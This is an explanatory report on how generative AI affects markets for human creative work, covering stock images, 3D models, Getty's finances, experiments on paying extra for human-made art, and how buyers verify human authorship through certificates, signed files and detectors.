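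Comic artists may not have kept their advantage. It depended on the difficulty image generators had in 2022 with keeping a character consistent. Kim and colleagues' data end in March 2023, and generators have since become much better at this. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what happened to illustrators than of whether comics are safe from displacement. If comic artists also lost some viewers, the comparison understates the effect on illustrators.

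Counts of uploads and bookmarks also don't measure income. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12% of creative professionals had lost income to generative AI over the previous year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Of those surveyed, 9.3% lost between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% lost more than half. Some lost contracts, while others kept the work but faced lower fees, shorter deadlines and clients who required them to use AI, which counts of pictures don't show.

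### Generated 3D models that sell poorly

CGTrader is a marketplace for digital 3D models, which architects, video producers and game designers use in their work. It began accepting generated models around mid-2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reported CGTrader's figures for June 2025 to May 2026. One in six uploaded models was generated, but generated models made up only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue.

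The average generated sale therefore earned about 42% as much as the average human one. If 1,000 sales bring in $9,000, generated models account for 26 sales and $100, or about $3.85 each. The other 974 sales bring in $8,900, or about $9.14 each.

The gap between one in six uploads and 2.6% of sales is harder to interpret. If the one in six refers to new uploads, CGTrader is comparing a year's uploads with sales from a catalogue of more than two million models, most of them older. If sellers uploaded 200,000 models that year, about 33,000 would be generated. That is 1.7% of a catalogue of two million, so with 2.6% of sales, generated models would have sold more often than the average model. If sellers uploaded 600,000, generated models would be 5% of the catalogue and would have sold about half as often as the average. At about 312,000 uploads, they would have sold as often as the average.

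Even that calculation is rough, because models uploaded late in the year had little time to sell, while old ones include proven favourites and files nobody wants. A fair test would compare human and generated models uploaded in the same month over their first 90 days, much as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with novels. Revenue per sale doesn't have this problem, although generated models may be cheaper partly because they depict simpler objects.

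Customers' own experience is better evidence of a quality gap. One in five had tried a generated model and found it inadequate, while one in twenty had tried one that worked well. Dalia Lasaite, CGTrader's chief executive, said that buyers wanted very high quality and so preferred human-made models "at least at this point." Generated images may have sold so much better on Goldberg and Lam's platform because a stock picture only has to look right, while a 3D model also has to work inside the buyer's project. Human modellers' advantage could therefore shrink as the generators improve.

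### Editorial, enterprise and cheap images at Getty

Getty sells editorial and creative images. In the second quarter of 2026, its editorial revenue rose 9.2% from a year earlier to $96.5 million, while its creative revenue fell 2.6% to $127.4 million, according to Getty Images' *Form 8-K* (2026). Adjusted for exchange rates, editorial revenue rose 7.6% and creative revenue fell 4.3%.

One quarter's figures are weak evidence of editorial growth. The men's football World Cup began in June 2026, and the same quarter of 2025 had no comparable event. American congressional elections also fall in even-numbered years. A comparison with 2022, which also had congressional elections, would mislead because that year's World Cup took place in November and December. Separating a lasting rise from the effects of these events would take at least four years of quarterly figures.

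Getty's figures for customers cover twelve months, so the calendar affects them less.

| Twelve months to June | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought something | 707,000 | 636,000 | −10% |
| Annual subscribers | 321,000 | 240,000 | −25% |
| Paid downloads | 93 million | 90 million | −3% |

The download figures exclude editorial subscriptions, so they mainly reflect the market where generated images compete. Getty lost a quarter of its annual subscribers, but downloads barely fell and downloads per customer rose from about 132 to 142, so the customers who left must have been mostly light users. Getty also reported weakness in iStock's online sales and growth among large business customers. This fits the quality-tier model, in which the buyers who care least about quality leave first.

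Image generators may not be the only cause. According to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026), Getty's management pointed to generative AI's effect on how many customers it gains through search. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never see a link to iStock. Even if nobody thought generated pictures were good enough, that would hurt a cheap online shop more than a sales team that deals with large companies.

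Large customers also pay for legal safety. A company that puts a generated picture in an advertisement could face a claim that the picture copies someone's work or uses someone's likeness. Agencies reduce this risk by checking ownership and releases, and some offer indemnification, a promise to cover the customer's losses if someone sues over the picture. Goldberg and Lam regard reliable sourcing and copyright as the main benefit to buyers of the platform they study.

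Such a guarantee does not necessarily protect photographers, because a customer who wants a legally safe picture can stay with the agency and buy generated images instead of photographs. Getty banned generated uploads in September 2022, but it now sells its own image generator, trained on content it had permission to use, and indemnifies the results. Shutterstock also offered its own generated images early on. It barred images from other companies' generators while working with OpenAI, and promised a fund to pay the artists whose work had trained the software, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023).

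Editorial work also mattered in the failed merger between Getty and Shutterstock. In February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority provisionally found no competition problem in the global market for stock content, but a substantial one in UK editorial content, according to Shutterstock (2026). The authority would clear the merger only if Shutterstock's editorial business was sold. Getty's board refused the sale and ended the merger agreement in July. The regulator's distinction is consistent with news pictures having fewer substitutes than generic ones. It could also mean only that few agencies cover British news, whether or not generated images compete with them.

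Getty filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with about $1.46 billion of debt (Rijo, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*, 2026). The plan, which a court will consider on 14 December, would wipe out Getty's shareholders and make the Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development the owners. Getty expects to keep paying photographers as usual (Getty Images, *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment*, 2026).

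The bankruptcy is poor evidence that demand for photographs has collapsed. Getty's business still made $62.3 million in the second quarter before interest, tax and similar items, on revenue of $229.1 million, but it used $122.6 million of cash. Getty spent $110.9 million on a lawsuit over its share warrants and $37.4 million on interest for money borrowed to finance the merger, and received $31.5 million from insurance. Without those three items, the outflow would have been about $6 million. A company with less debt could have survived the same fall in sales, although weaker demand for creative images made Getty's debt harder to carry.

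### How the early predictions did

In January 2023, *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* raised the possibility of "a grand shift from skilled to unskilled labor" in freelance art. It gave no date or size for the shift, so it can't simply be judged right or wrong. The evidence from Pixiv supports part of it, since newcomers made most of the generated work and established artists rarely switched. But nobody measured how skilled the newcomers were. On the stock platform, the work still done by people went to sellers with slightly better pictures.

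Photographers on the platform's forums were more pessimistic when it announced its policy. One asked how anyone could compete with people who generate a hundred images with no trouble. Buyers did not abandon human work over the period Goldberg and Lam studied, when human-made images kept around 70% of their former sales. The photographers' worry was closer to right about how crowded the market would become. Human-made images fell from 100% to 64% of new uploads in the study's markets, and another forum user said generated images made up 85–90% of new uploads across the whole site.

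The evidence is weaker for the opposite claim, that generated images do not compete with the human work used to train the generators. Goldberg and Lam describe how OpenAI and other AI companies have relied on this claim in copyright disputes. In a marketplace that labelled generated images, sales of human-made images fell by more than a quarter on both sets of estimates. Many buyers there chose generated images even though they cost the same as human-made ones.

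## Whether buyers pay more for human-made work

People buying a stock picture of a tennis ball for a brochure are among the least likely to care whether a human made it. They might care more if they were buying a novel, a song or a print for the living room. Economists and psychologists have run experiments to measure how much extra, if anything, people will pay for human-made work.

### Why a human maker might matter

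Most of the proposed reasons are older than generative AI. Kruger and colleagues (2004) described an effort heuristic, in which people treat the effort behind a work as a sign of its quality because quality is hard to judge. Readers would think a poem was better if they believed it took weeks rather than an evening. Luxury brands use the same idea in their advertising. The luggage maker Rimowa filmed its 2026 holiday campaign with puppets that took about 200 hours each, then released footage of its artists at work, as Rahmanan (2026) reported in *Why luxury brands are selling a future without AI*.

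Generated work can also take effort, as when someone spends days refining a picture. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and found that signs of effort improved opinions of generated work too.

According to Newman and Bloom (2012), an original painting is worth so much more than a perfect copy partly because the artist touched it, and people feel that something of the artist remains in it. Digital illustrators can't benefit from this physical contact, but they, like painters, could benefit from a sense of contact with the maker's mind. *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity* (Dillion, Hester and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies in which art seemed more authentic when it appeared to reveal its creator's experience, emotions and intentions, which may be why even a replica can feel authentic.

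Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) called buyers' preference for handmade products the "handmade effect" and explained it partly by buyers' feeling that such products contain their maker's love. That explanation applies better to a mug bought as a present than to a company logo.

Exclusivity, by contrast, depends on what other people can't have. In an experiment by the economists Alex Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. Imas explained in *What will be scarce?* that the buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. A factory can also limit an edition, so exclusivity favours human makers only if buyers doubt that a generated item can be truly scarce. Imas thinks they do, and expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" of goods and services whose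 value depends partly on a human having provided them.

### Separating the work from the label

A human-made song may sell for more than a generated one simply because it is better. To isolate the human-made premium, an experimenter has to change what people know about a work's origin without changing the work. In an invented experiment, people hear one human-made song and one generated song, and only half of them learn who made each. The table shows the average amount they would pay.

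| | Origin hidden | Origin shown |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made song | $0.50 | $0.55 |
| Generated song | $0.60 | $0.45 |
| Human-made minus generated | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |

Listeners pay 10 cents more for the generated song when they don't know the origin, but 10 cents more for the human-made one when they do. The human-made premium is this 20-cent shift. An experimenter who compared just the labelled songs would find a premium of only 10 cents, because the generated song was better to begin with.

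When listeners learned each song's origin, they were willing to pay 5 cents more for the human-made song and 15 cents less for the generated one. The 15-cent drop is the disclosure effect, the change in ratings or payment when people learn that a work was generated. If a musician's rivals don't admit to using AI, labelling her own song as human-made earns her only the 5 cents.

Experiments disagree about whether naming the source does more to raise ratings of human work or to lower ratings of AI work. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* that people preferred the AI's version of persuasive content when they did not know the source. Naming the source raised ratings of the human content without lowering ratings of the AI content, according to MIT Sloan. Other researchers have found a clear penalty for the AI label on stories and poems.

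A simpler design labels the same work in two ways. For example, everyone reads the same story, but half are told that a person wrote it and half that a machine did. This rules out differences in the work itself, but researchers have to deceive one of the groups.

For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned charcoal drawings, logos and watercolour landscapes from artists, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make new versions of them. People graded the pictures for creativity and then bid for them at auction. Such bids indicate which pictures people would rather own, but measuring whether buyers pay more for a picture because a person made it would require bids on the same picture under different labels.

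The results also depend on whether answering costs people money. Someone who disapproves of AI can give a picture a low rating without spending anything. People can also say "I would pay $15 for this" without having to pay. When Sultana and colleagues asked people whether they would pay more for human-made work, 72.9% said yes, but respondents did not have to name an amount or buy anything.

A measure of willingness to pay is incentivised when a buyer's answer can commit them to spending real money. In the usual method, the buyer names a maximum price and a computer draws a price at random. If the random price is no higher than the maximum, the buyer pays the random price and gets the item. Otherwise they keep their money.

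Under this method, a reader does best by stating exactly what the ending of a story is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 20 cents. If she says 30 and the computer draws 25, she has to pay 5 cents more than the ending is worth to her. If she says 10 and the computer draws 15, she misses the chance to buy it for 5 cents less than it is worth to her.

### Experiments that found a premium

Early experiments mostly collected opinions. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) used only AI-generated pictures, made with Artbreeder. People gave higher ratings to the ones labelled as human-made, according to The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated*. They were also more likely to believe in a story behind a picture when they thought a person had made it, and this increased their enjoyment of how it looked. This fits the idea that people value contact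 with a maker's mind, although no person had made these pictures.

Columbia Business School researchers C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar asked people about the creativity and monetary value of 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half generated by AI in similar styles. In one exercise, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% lower than art labelled as human-made. They only estimated what the art was worth and did not have to buy it at that price.

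In the Columbia study, the human label raised a picture's value only when people saw it beside pictures labelled as AI-made. The study's paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, also reports that a picture labelled as human-made seemed more creative next to AI-labelled pictures than next to other human-labelled ones. A gallery that shows only paintings by people might therefore gain nothing from saying so. Horton advised artists at fairs to remind visitors how much of the art sold online is AI-generated.

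*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The main reason seemed to be that the writing felt less authentic. The penalty appeared across 16 experiments, according to Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*, and methods that earlier research had suggested did not remove it. But the experiments measured how people evaluated the writing, so they don't show whether anyone would have paid less for it.

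Imas and Graelin Mandel came closer to market conditions by having people bid for physical art prints with varying descriptions of how much AI was involved. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print but 21% to the value of an AI-generated one. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies the seller says exist.

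These percentages measure the gain from exclusivity within each type of work, not the difference in price between human and AI work. If both prints were worth $10 when many copies existed, the only copy would be worth $14.40 if human-made and $12.10 if generated, a 19% premium for the human-made print. But if the human-made print started at $8, its only copy would be worth $11.52, still less than the generated one. The result supports a premium specifically for unique objects, though generated work also gains 21% from scarcity.

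Some evidence comes from music, a product that anyone can copy. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement ran three studies of attitudes to AI-generated music. In the first, conducted in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, most respondents were not averse to the idea. In a 2024 experiment with electronic dance music, labelling songs as AI-generated did not lower their ratings.

Their last study, also from 2024, used the design in the table above, with both pop and electronic dance songs. Listeners thought the generated songs were better. When they learned that a song was generated, they were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it, mainly because of pop listeners. Friedrichsen and colleagues don't report the size of this effect or whether listeners spent real money, so it is uncertain how much extra a musician could charge for human-made songs.

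### Experiments with real money

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared ratings and real payments in the same experiment. In December 2024 they gave 654 American adults a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the story in imitation of Brown's style. Half the readers believed that Brown had written it, and the others learned that it came from ChatGPT.

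The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. To read the ending, people could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes copying out text. A random draw decided whether the money or the time would count, and how much of it the ending would require.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower than the other readers did, so a typical reader who knew gave it a lower rating than about 61% of the others. But the two groups would pay almost the same for the ending, about 18 cents on average, with a difference of 0.2 cents. The time they would work for it differed by less than 2%.

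Abel and Johnson's result is strong evidence against a large premium for this story but weak evidence against one of 7%. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher would pay 4.8 cents more. If the label's effect on ratings carried over to payment at that rate, it would reduce payment by about 1.3 cents, or 7%. Abel and Johnson could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations, which their other figures suggest is roughly 2.5 cents.

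Abel and Johnson also found no sign that the average hid a minority who would pay a lot more for human writing, since the whole spread of payments looked alike in the two groups. About 37% of people said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they find it more meaningful or care about writers' livelihoods. Among these people, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but hardly changed what they would actually pay.

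Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with computer games, published in October 2026, involved 1,025 people and more than 1,600 games. The designers included 296 amateurs and 180 people with creative jobs, such as game developers and graphic designers. Each started from a plain game similar to Tetris or Pong and had three chances to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. For the rival games, a language model wrote a single instruction to the same agent, with no chance to test the result.

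Consumers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. In the first study, they would pay an average of $0.47 for an AI-designed game and $0.37 for one designed by an amateur. A separate group of 549 consumers judged professionals' games along with others, and they too would pay less for the professionals' games than for the AI's.

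Some consumers saw labels showing who had designed each game, and others did not. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. The human-made premium was therefore 0.8 cents, too small to distinguish from zero. Consumers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 93% of games. Telling them that the human designer would receive their payment made no difference either, which suggests they would not pay more to support people's livelihoods.

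The estimate is imprecise, however. A calculation from the reported statistics shows that the premium could be as high as about 7 cents. Even that would do little more than cancel the AI's advantage in quality, and it would fall far short of a price difference such as that between a $40 illustration and a $5 generated one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's "human-designed" games were also made with a lot of AI help. The label said the designer had worked with an AI, so consumers were choosing between a person using AI and an AI alone. In the Columbia experiments, people valued joint work by humans and AI more than work by AI alone but less than purely human work. A game coded by hand might therefore have earned a larger premium. The designers were also strangers to the consumers, and each game lasted about a minute, so consumers had little time to become interested in the designer.

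Auctions of art prints avoid some of these limits because the buyer takes home an object. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned laboratory auctions with 240 people, 60 in each group. The resulting paper was *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. Judging by how much the bids varied, groups of that size could reliably reveal only differences of about £1.20 or more in average bids.

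Timo Heinrich joined them for a larger experiment in 2026. Its plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), called for four groups of 252 people, enough to detect a difference of about 58p. Some people would bid on art prints and others on mugs printed with haikus. Each bidder would see only human-made or only AI-made pictures or poems, and would know which. Bidders would have £12 each and compete in sets of four. The highest bidder would win the item and pay the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the item was worth to them.

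The team first removed any pictures and poems whose origin people could guess, then matched human and generated items by how much people said they would pay for them without labels. Since each bidder would see only one kind of work, the contrast that raised values in the Columbia experiments could not affect the bids. The researchers predicted lower bids for AI work in both prints and mugs. *A Silver Lining?* (2026), Hamburg University of Technology's 23 July notice announcing the finished paper, does not give the results, so the experiment is not yet evidence for or against a premium.

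### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Most of the experiments that found a premium relied on ratings or judgements of value. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who knew about the AI rated the story lower but offered about as much for the ending as other readers did, so a lower rating is poor evidence of a lower price. People may sincerely prefer human work and still not think about that preference when they want to know how a story ends.

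An AI label may also matter more when buyers haven't tried the work. The readers had finished half the story before they named a price, and the game players had tried each game. Someone choosing a novel from a web page has read none of it, and may take the label as a warning about quality. Conlon and Schwardmann's designers had similarly low expectations before they saw the AI's work. Amateurs predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Once they had read the AI's idea, they expected its game to sell for more. Some of the predicted gap was probably overconfidence about their own games. But a premium based on low expectations of AI would shrink as buyers get used to good generated work, whereas a preference for human origin itself could last.

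Expectations cannot explain everything, because the listeners in Friedrichsen and colleagues' study had heard the songs and still reacted to the label. Their reaction seems to depend on the type of product. Pop listeners may care about the singer's life and feelings, while fans of electronic dance music already expect machines to make much of the sound. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) likewise found that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly when they buy something for its symbolic meaning.

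A 2025 advertising study that Rahmanan describes supports the same conclusion. People were less likely to click on a Chanel advertisement when told it was AI-generated, but telling them this about a Victoria's Secret advertisement had no statistically significant effect. In further experiments, consumers associated luxury with effort, and advertisements that took less effort seemed less authentic to the brand. Clicks are better evidence than ratings because they are behaviour, but clicking costs nothing. The study was also about Chanel's advertising, so it does not show that anyone would pay more for a handbag because a person had drawn the advertisement.

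Physical uniqueness could explain why the evidence from prints looks better for human makers than the evidence from games and stories. An oil painting gives the buyer exclusivity and an object the maker has touched, while a game or a story is a file that anyone can copy. If so, a painter who sells originals has more protection than an illustrator who sells downloads, even if buyers like their pictures equally. Haiku mugs fall in between, since a person may have written the poem but a machine printed it.

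Buyers may care more about whether they know the maker than about whether the maker is human. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between producers and consumers might create a preference that a label does not. Abel and Johnson's readers saw a short biography of Jason Brown and still paid no extra for a story they thought was by him, but a short biography is a weak substitute for years of reading someone's books. Buyers will also pay a great deal for machine-made art with a famous name attached. Christie's 2025 auction of AI art raised $728,784, including $277,200 for a work by Refik Anadol, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). A portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million in 2024. A famous name can therefore support a high price even when little human labour went into the picture.

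The sums in the story and game experiments were tiny, which could bias the results in either direction. People may not consult their values over a few cents, but supporting a human designer would have cost them almost nothing, and they still did not do it. Someone spending $2,000 on a painting would probably think harder about who made it.

Abel and Johnson point out that their readers decided in private, whereas some people may pay more for human work to show others what they value. A painting on the wall can serve that purpose better than a minute of a computer game, provided that the owners and their guests believe a person painted it.

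## How buyers learn who made a work

A painter can charge extra for human work only if buyers can find out that a person made it. Buyers can try to judge from the work itself, or they can use its provenance, meaning reliable information about who or what made it and how.

### Guessing from the work itself

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures and asked whether a person or an AI had made each one. People had made 24 of them, the oldest in the fifteenth century, and image generators had made the other 26. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 people who took this "AI Art Turing Test". The median respondent got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%.

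The blogger had left out generated pictures with obvious faults such as deformed hands, so the test was harder than spotting a typical generated picture at the time. Generators have improved since, so the task may be harder now. Knowledge of art helped a little, with people who described art as their job or greatest passion averaging 66.9%.

Respondents tended to credit their favourite pictures to people. They judged their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each respondent answered "human" and how often each picture was judged human-made. After that adjustment, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The increase was nearly the same for generated favourites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4), so liking a picture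 did not help respondents work out who made it.

Buyers who dislike AI art are presumably among the most willing to pay for human work. Yet 47% of the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art chose a generated work as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it. This happened even though the group scored 63.9% overall at telling human work from generated work, better than any group with a higher opinion of AI art.

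Respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen among those they already believed were human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed a poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its origin. Poets including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson wrote five of the poems, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the style of other poets. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human wrote a poem for each extra point they gave it for quality on a seven-point scale. But they rated the generated poems higher, at 5.30 on average against 4.18 for the human ones, and identified only 47.3% of the poems correctly, which is worse than chance.

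Porter and Machery also told one group that named poets had written all the poems, and another that an AI program had. The poets' names raised ratings by 0.81 points compared with the AI label. Readers who had to guess rated the poems they thought a human had written 0.89 points higher than the ones they thought were generated. A generated poem that passes for human may therefore benefit about as much as one falsely credited to a poet, though some readers may have guessed "human" because they liked the poem. Nobody in either study bought anything, so the results don't show how much a seller could earn this way.

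### When buyers cannot tell

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the standard account of adverse selection, in which sellers of good products leave a market because buyers can't tell which products are good. His example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to pictures of unknown origin.

Suppose buyers value a picture at $30 if they know a person made it and $10 if they know it was generated. A human-made picture costs $18 to make, and a generated one costs nothing. If the pictures carry no labels and a share h of them are human-made, buyers will pay

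30h + 10(1 − h) = 10 + 20h

Human makers cover their costs only if the price, 10 + 20h, is at least $18, so at least 40% of the pictures must be human-made. With 40 human-made and 60 generated pictures, the price is exactly $18. If sellers add another 60 generated pictures, the human share falls to a quarter and the price to $15. Human makers then lose $3 on each picture, and as they leave, the price falls towards $10. Buyers can no longer get human-made pictures, even though these are worth $30 to them and cost $18 to make.

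Suppose a maker can get a certificate of human origin for $2. Every human-made picture passes. Sellers also submit every generated picture, and some of those pass too. Buyers assume that any picture without a certificate is generated.

1. A human maker now needs $20 to cover the picture and the certificate.
2. Buyers will pay 10 + 20c for a certified picture, where c is the human share of certified pictures.
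3. This reaches $20 when c is one half, so generated pictures can make up at most half of the certified ones.
4. With 40 human-made pictures, at most 40 generated ones can slip through.

If there are 60 generated pictures, the certificate pays if up to two thirds of them pass the check (40 ÷ 60). If there are 960, it pays only if no more than about 4% pass (40 ÷ 960). A check that worked well enough in a small market can therefore fail when generated work becomes plentiful, even if each generated picture is no more convincing than before.

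Charging for every application, including rejected ones, loosens this limit. When certified pictures sell for $20, a certificate adds $10 to the price of a generated one. If one in five generated pictures is approved, a cheat pays $2 for a one-in-five chance of an extra $10 and only breaks even. Sellers would stop after submitting about 200 generated pictures, of which 40 would pass, however many more they had. The certificate could then survive even if up to 20% of the generated pictures submitted were wrongly approved. This depends on a real chance of rejection, which some certificates lack.

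### Labels, certificates and other evidence

The main ways of showing origin differ in who does the checking and how easily a seller can cheat.

| Evidence | Who checks | Cost to the maker | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared label | Often nobody, sometimes the platform | Nothing | Say nothing, or lie |
| Human-authorship certificate | A writers' organisation checks the author's identity | Free to members of the US scheme, $10 per title for others | Sign a false statement |
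| Signed file history | Software checks digital signatures | A camera or program that supports it | Photograph a generated picture |
| Detector | Whoever runs the software | Little money, but a risk of false accusation | Rewrite the output until it passes |
| Process evidence | Usually an agent or publisher | Time spent keeping records | Retype generated text |
| Known maker's reputation | Readers, critics and colleagues | Years of work | Use AI secretly |

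Self-declared labels put honest sellers at a disadvantage if the label lowers the price. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the novelist Coral Hart, who told the Guardian about writing 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose their AI use. Amazon requires self-publishing authors to tell the company about AI use, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found no disclosure on any novel in their Amazon sample. Labels are probably more reliable where sellers can lose their accounts for false ones, as on the stock-image platform Goldberg and Lam studied.

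The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books. An outside company verifies only the author's identity and nobody vets the text, although Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* describes authors submitting their work for third-party verification. The Guild knows of no truly reliable test for generated text, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*. Instead, authors sign an agreement that the text is human-written, and the Guild can take legal action against those who lie.

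That threat has to be large if cheats are rarely caught. Suppose the mark would bring a generated novel an extra $500, the fee is $10 and the chance of getting caught is 5%. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed $490, so the penalty itself must exceed $9,800. The Guild warns of significant damages, but it also expects that enforcement could easily cost six figures. A $10 fee paid on each of 5,000 titles would raise just $50,000.

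Limits on quantity may do more to stop mass production. The Authors Guild lets each author register ten titles a year unless it gives special permission, so 370 novels would take 37 years to register. The identity check makes it harder to get around the limit with pen names, but the limit doesn't stop someone who generates one novel a year.

By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles in the American scheme. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that the UK's Society of Authors launched its own scheme that month and had over 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September. *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the union opened a scheme to its almost 3,000 members in late November. These schemes cover a small share of the books on sale, so buyers can infer very little from a missing mark. The certificate in the picture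 example was worth having because buyers assumed that everything else was generated. Readers who assume that humans wrote most unmarked novels have less reason to pay extra for a marked one.

Photographers can attach a signed history to an image file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The camera calculates a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key. An editing program can add a signed entry for each change. If someone alters the picture without adding an entry, the code no longer matches the image, and software can detect the change.

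A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a generated picture on a screen. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for signing images after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken. Some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phones can sign pictures, but many websites remove the record when someone uploads a file, so a missing record doesn't mean that a picture is generated. The standard doesn't help novelists much either, since a word processor can sign a file wherever the words came from.

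AI detectors work without the maker's cooperation, so they are the only option when a seller doesn't say who made a work. A platform can run one on everything it receives, as the music service Deezer does. Publishers and agents tend to use them on individual manuscripts they find suspicious, where a wrong result can do more harm.

Several companies sell software that records how a writer works. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED article, describes programs such as Workings and Human Ink that can log keystrokes, save revisions or add time stamps. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram, objects that a cheat can type out generated text by hand or use a program that imitates typing. His company sells a rival product, but the objection is sound. Honest writers may also have incomplete records, because many move between documents and dictate notes on their phones.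 Such records are better at making cheating laborious than at proving who wrote a book, since retyping 370 generated novels, for example, would take a long time.

Reputation discourages deception, because a novelist with loyal readers risks losing future sales if they discover it. A seller with 21 pen names, by contrast, can abandon one and carry on. Reputation also gives established writers an advantage over newcomers, who may be just as honest but have little to lose and no record to point to.

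### Work that is partly generated

The lemons model treats every work as either human-made or generated, but many real works are a mixture. The Authors Guild's mark allows only a trivial amount of generated text. An author can use a spelling checker, brainstorm with AI at a high level, or have it compile the index, but cannot let it rewrite whole sentences. The Guild says that using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if none of its text appears in the book, but the formal definition covers only the text.

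How much the use of AI in a book matters to a reader depends on why they want human work. A reader who values contact with an author's mind may care more about a generated plot than about a few generated sentences, while one who wants to support writers' livelihoods may accept both if a writer gets paid. A single mark cannot give both readers the information they want. Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Publishers in Belgium are considering a no-AI mark.

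Publishers also have a legal reason to ask who made a work. As SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out, American copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship. A publisher that pays for exclusive rights to a largely generated novel may be unable to stop others from copying much of the text.

### False accusations

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the works it flags when few works are generated. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts and uses a detector that flags 90% of generated manuscripts and 1% of human ones. If 100 of the manuscripts are generated, the detector flags 90 of them and 9 human ones, so one in eleven flags is wrong. If only 10 are generated, it flags 9 of them and about 10 human ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

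A writer accused of using AI can find it very difficult to answer the accusation. In 2026 the literary agent Sara O'Keefe dropped *Wild Horse Country*, a debut novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, although the author had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. Pangram's detector had flagged the book and two others had not, according to a post by Kathleen Schmidt. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write it, The Bookseller reported in *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Both the drafts and the detector's result are limited as evidence, because a writer could produce such drafts from generated text and the detector's error rate on novels of this kind is not known.

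Fourteen publishers bid for a first crime novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, who got a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million. In July 2026 Falade's agents withdrew the manuscript. SmarterArticles reports that the agents said they could no longer substantiate what Falade had told them about AI use, but did not say that AI had written the book. Falade denies that it did and cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages.

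In the certificate example, if the certifier wrongly rejects a human maker's picture, the maker has spent $20 and can sell it for only $10. A stricter check passes fewer generated works but usually rejects more human ones, so it can drive out some of the people it is meant to protect. The Authors Guild opposes forcing writers to prove that they did not use AI.

### Publishers as guarantors

A reader who trusts a publisher doesn't need to investigate each author. Hachette's withdrawal of Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* in March 2026 is a useful test of how far readers can rely on publishers in this way. According to the New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, it seems to have been the first time a major publishing house pulled a commercial novel over evidence of AI use.

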